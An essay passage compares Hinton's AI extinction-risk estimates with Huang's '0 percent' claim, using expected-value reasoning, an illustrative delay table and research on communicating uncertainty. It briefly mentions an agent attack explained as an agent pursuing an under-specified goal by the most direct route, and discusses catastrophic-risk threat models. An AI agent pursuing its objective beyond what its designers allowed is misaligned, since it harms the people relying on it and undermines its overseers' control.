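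Premise 4 has a different weakness. A passenger can decline to board and catch the next bus a few minutes later, but no individual can opt out of AI development, and a company that stops may only leave the work to its competitors. This makes the moral complaint stronger, since most of the people exposed to the risk never chose it. It also makes the advice "don't get on" harder to follow, because companies and governments would have to agree to it together. Huang would say that each company can simply refuse to ship, but one company's refusal does not protect its customers, or anyone else, from what the other companies release.

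The benefits bear on premise 5. A commuter gives up little by waiting, but someone having a heart attack might take a bus with bad brakes if it were the only way to reach a hospital. Let B be the benefit of a safe arrival, L the loss in a crash, and p the probability of a crash. Boarding is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L

or, rearranged, if B / L is greater than p / (1 − p). At 10 percent, the benefit has to be worth more than a ninth of the loss. At 1 percent, it has to be worth more than a ninety-ninth. Arriving at work on time is not worth a ninety-ninth of a life, so the commuter should refuse at 1 percent as well, and at much lower risks than that. Hinton thinks AI is too valuable in medicine and education to refuse. His own conclusion is milder than step 6, since he wants companies to prove that their most powerful models are safe before releasing them. In the terms of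 his comparison, he wants someone to test the brakes before the bus leaves.

The best answer to the complaint that the figure is unscientific is that Hinton's recommendation hardly depends on it. A bus company should check the brakes whether the risk is 20 percent, 10 percent or 1 percent. The recommendation would still hold if Huang showed that the figure was wrong by a factor of ten, and the El País headline, if it was accurate, would not weaken the case for it.

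### When the size of the number matters

A government cannot use the same argument to decide how long to delay AI or how much to spend on making it safer, because those decisions depend on how large the risk is. Suppose, for illustration, that governments can agree to delay superintelligence, and that each year of safety research during the delay removes a tenth of the remaining risk of extinction. Suppose also that superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent a quarter of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year. A year's delay would then mean 15 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, another year of delay is worthwhile if a tenth of the remaining risk, multiplied by 8 billion, is more than 15 million. This is true when the remaining risk is above about 1.9 percent.

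| Risk at the start | Lives saved on average by the first year of delay | Years of delay worth having |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 0 |
| 10% | 80 million | 16 |
| 20% | 160 million | 23 |
| 50% | 400 million | 32 |

All the inputs except the population and the number of deaths are invented, and someone who counted future generations would accept much longer delays. But the pattern doesn't depend on the details. Raising the risk from 1 percent to 10 changes the answer from no delay to a long one. Raising it from 10 to 20, the two ends of Hinton's range, adds seven years, and raising it to 50 percent, which he told METR was the least his own view would allow, adds another nine. A minister could use Hinton's warning as it stands to decide whether to require safety tests, but would need a better estimate to choose between a delay of 16 years and one of 32.

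### Zero percent by the same standard

Huang told Klein that people should "be evidence based, be scientific", but his own figure does not meet that standard. He told CBS there was a 0 percent chance that the world would end in 2030, and he published no data or method to support this, just as Hinton had published none for his 10 percent. Huang's forecast is better than most of Hinton's in one respect, because it includes a date.

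Huang had been more careful before. President Trump telephoned him on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology conference, and called fear of AI a hoax. Huang didn't repeat the word, but said that apocalyptic predictions were not grounded in science and that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Dina (2026) observes in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that the remark about science was a claim about evidence, not probability. The difference matters because a lack of good evidence for 10 percent doesn't imply that there is good evidence for zero.

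Evidence for a very low risk usually comes from a long safety record. If a machine has run n times without an accident, and each run is independent, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the accident rate is below about 3/n. That limit is about 1 percent after 300 safe runs and 0.1 percent after 3,000. Nobody has ever run a superintelligence, so Huang's figure lacks supporting data just as Hinton's does.

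Evidence also cannot change a probability of exactly zero, because updating a belief means multiplying its odds by the strength of the new evidence, and zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A person who really held that probability would keep it whatever an AI system did. Huang obviously could change his mind, since he told Klein that uncontrollable labs would have to close. He probably meant "zero" in the usual conversational sense, as a firm way of saying that the chance is too small to worry about.

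On that reading, Huang's estimate is closer to Hinton's than it first appears. If Hinton's 10 percent over ten years is spread evenly, about 4 percent falls before the end of 2030, or less if the danger grows as AI improves. The LEAP experts' median estimate for a lesser catastrophe by 2030 would round to Huang's zero if AI progress is slow, but not if it is rapid. But Huang said nothing about the years after 2030, when most of Hinton's risk would fall.

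Huang did give Klein reasons for his confidence, which 冷眸 (2026), in *黄仁勋最新访谈*, a Chinese account of the whole interview, sets out at length. He said that AI has electrical power but no willpower, and that computer scientists have talked for decades about processes that "spawn" and "kill" one another without anybody thinking those processes were alive. He is right that such words can mislead, but Hinton's argument does not require AI to have a will. Huang himself explained the Hugging Face attack by saying that an agent takes the most direct route to its objective if its designers have not fully specified what it may do. Hinton's account of subgoals starts from much the same idea. Their real disagreement is over whether engineers can close such gaps before the systems become too capable to correct, and neither man's percentage helps to settle it.

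### A number, a range or words

If Hinton has a serious warning but no way to calculate the risk, he has to choose how to convey both. Psychologists have tested how people respond to several of the options, though mostly on topics very different from extinction.

Describing the risk only in words, as Hinton did on Channel 4 News when he spoke of "a significant chance", would avoid false precision, but people interpret such words differently. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled that his office had written in 1951 that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on that phrase what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave volunteers sentences from the reports of the UN's climate science panel, which uses "very likely" to mean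 a probability above 90 percent. The volunteers' interpretations varied widely and were generally closer to 50 percent than the panel intended, even when they could look up the definitions.

Numbers are clearer, and admitting uncertainty about them seems to reduce trust less than experts fear. Van der Bles, van der Linden, David Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. They showed people facts such as unemployment figures, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figures were. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

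That favours "10 to 20 percent" over both "10 percent" and "a serious risk". But a range around an unemployment figure comes from a known method, so readers can reasonably assume that the true value is probably inside it. They may assume the same of Hinton's range, but without that justification. His range excludes the "more than 50%" he gave as his own view and the estimates of most people who disagree with him. It is surprisingly narrow for someone who says that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. The bounds he gave CBS in 2025, more than 1 percent and less than 99, are a more honest statement of that ignorance, but they are almost useless for making decisions.

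How an expert describes his own confidence also affects how much people trust him. In 11 studies with about 4,800 participants, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found that people did not mind advisers who gave probabilities or ranges, but thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". If this applies to Hinton, listeners trust him less because he calls the estimate a "wild guess", not because he gives a range. Reporters who drop the phrase would then make him more persuasive while reporting his view less accurately. Hinton can hardly leave it out himself, because it is the most important thing to know about the number.

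In a later study across 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues found that readers understood the climate panel's phrases more consistently when each phrase's numerical range appeared in the same sentence. Hinton could similarly give his reasons every time he gives his numbers, as he did at METR.
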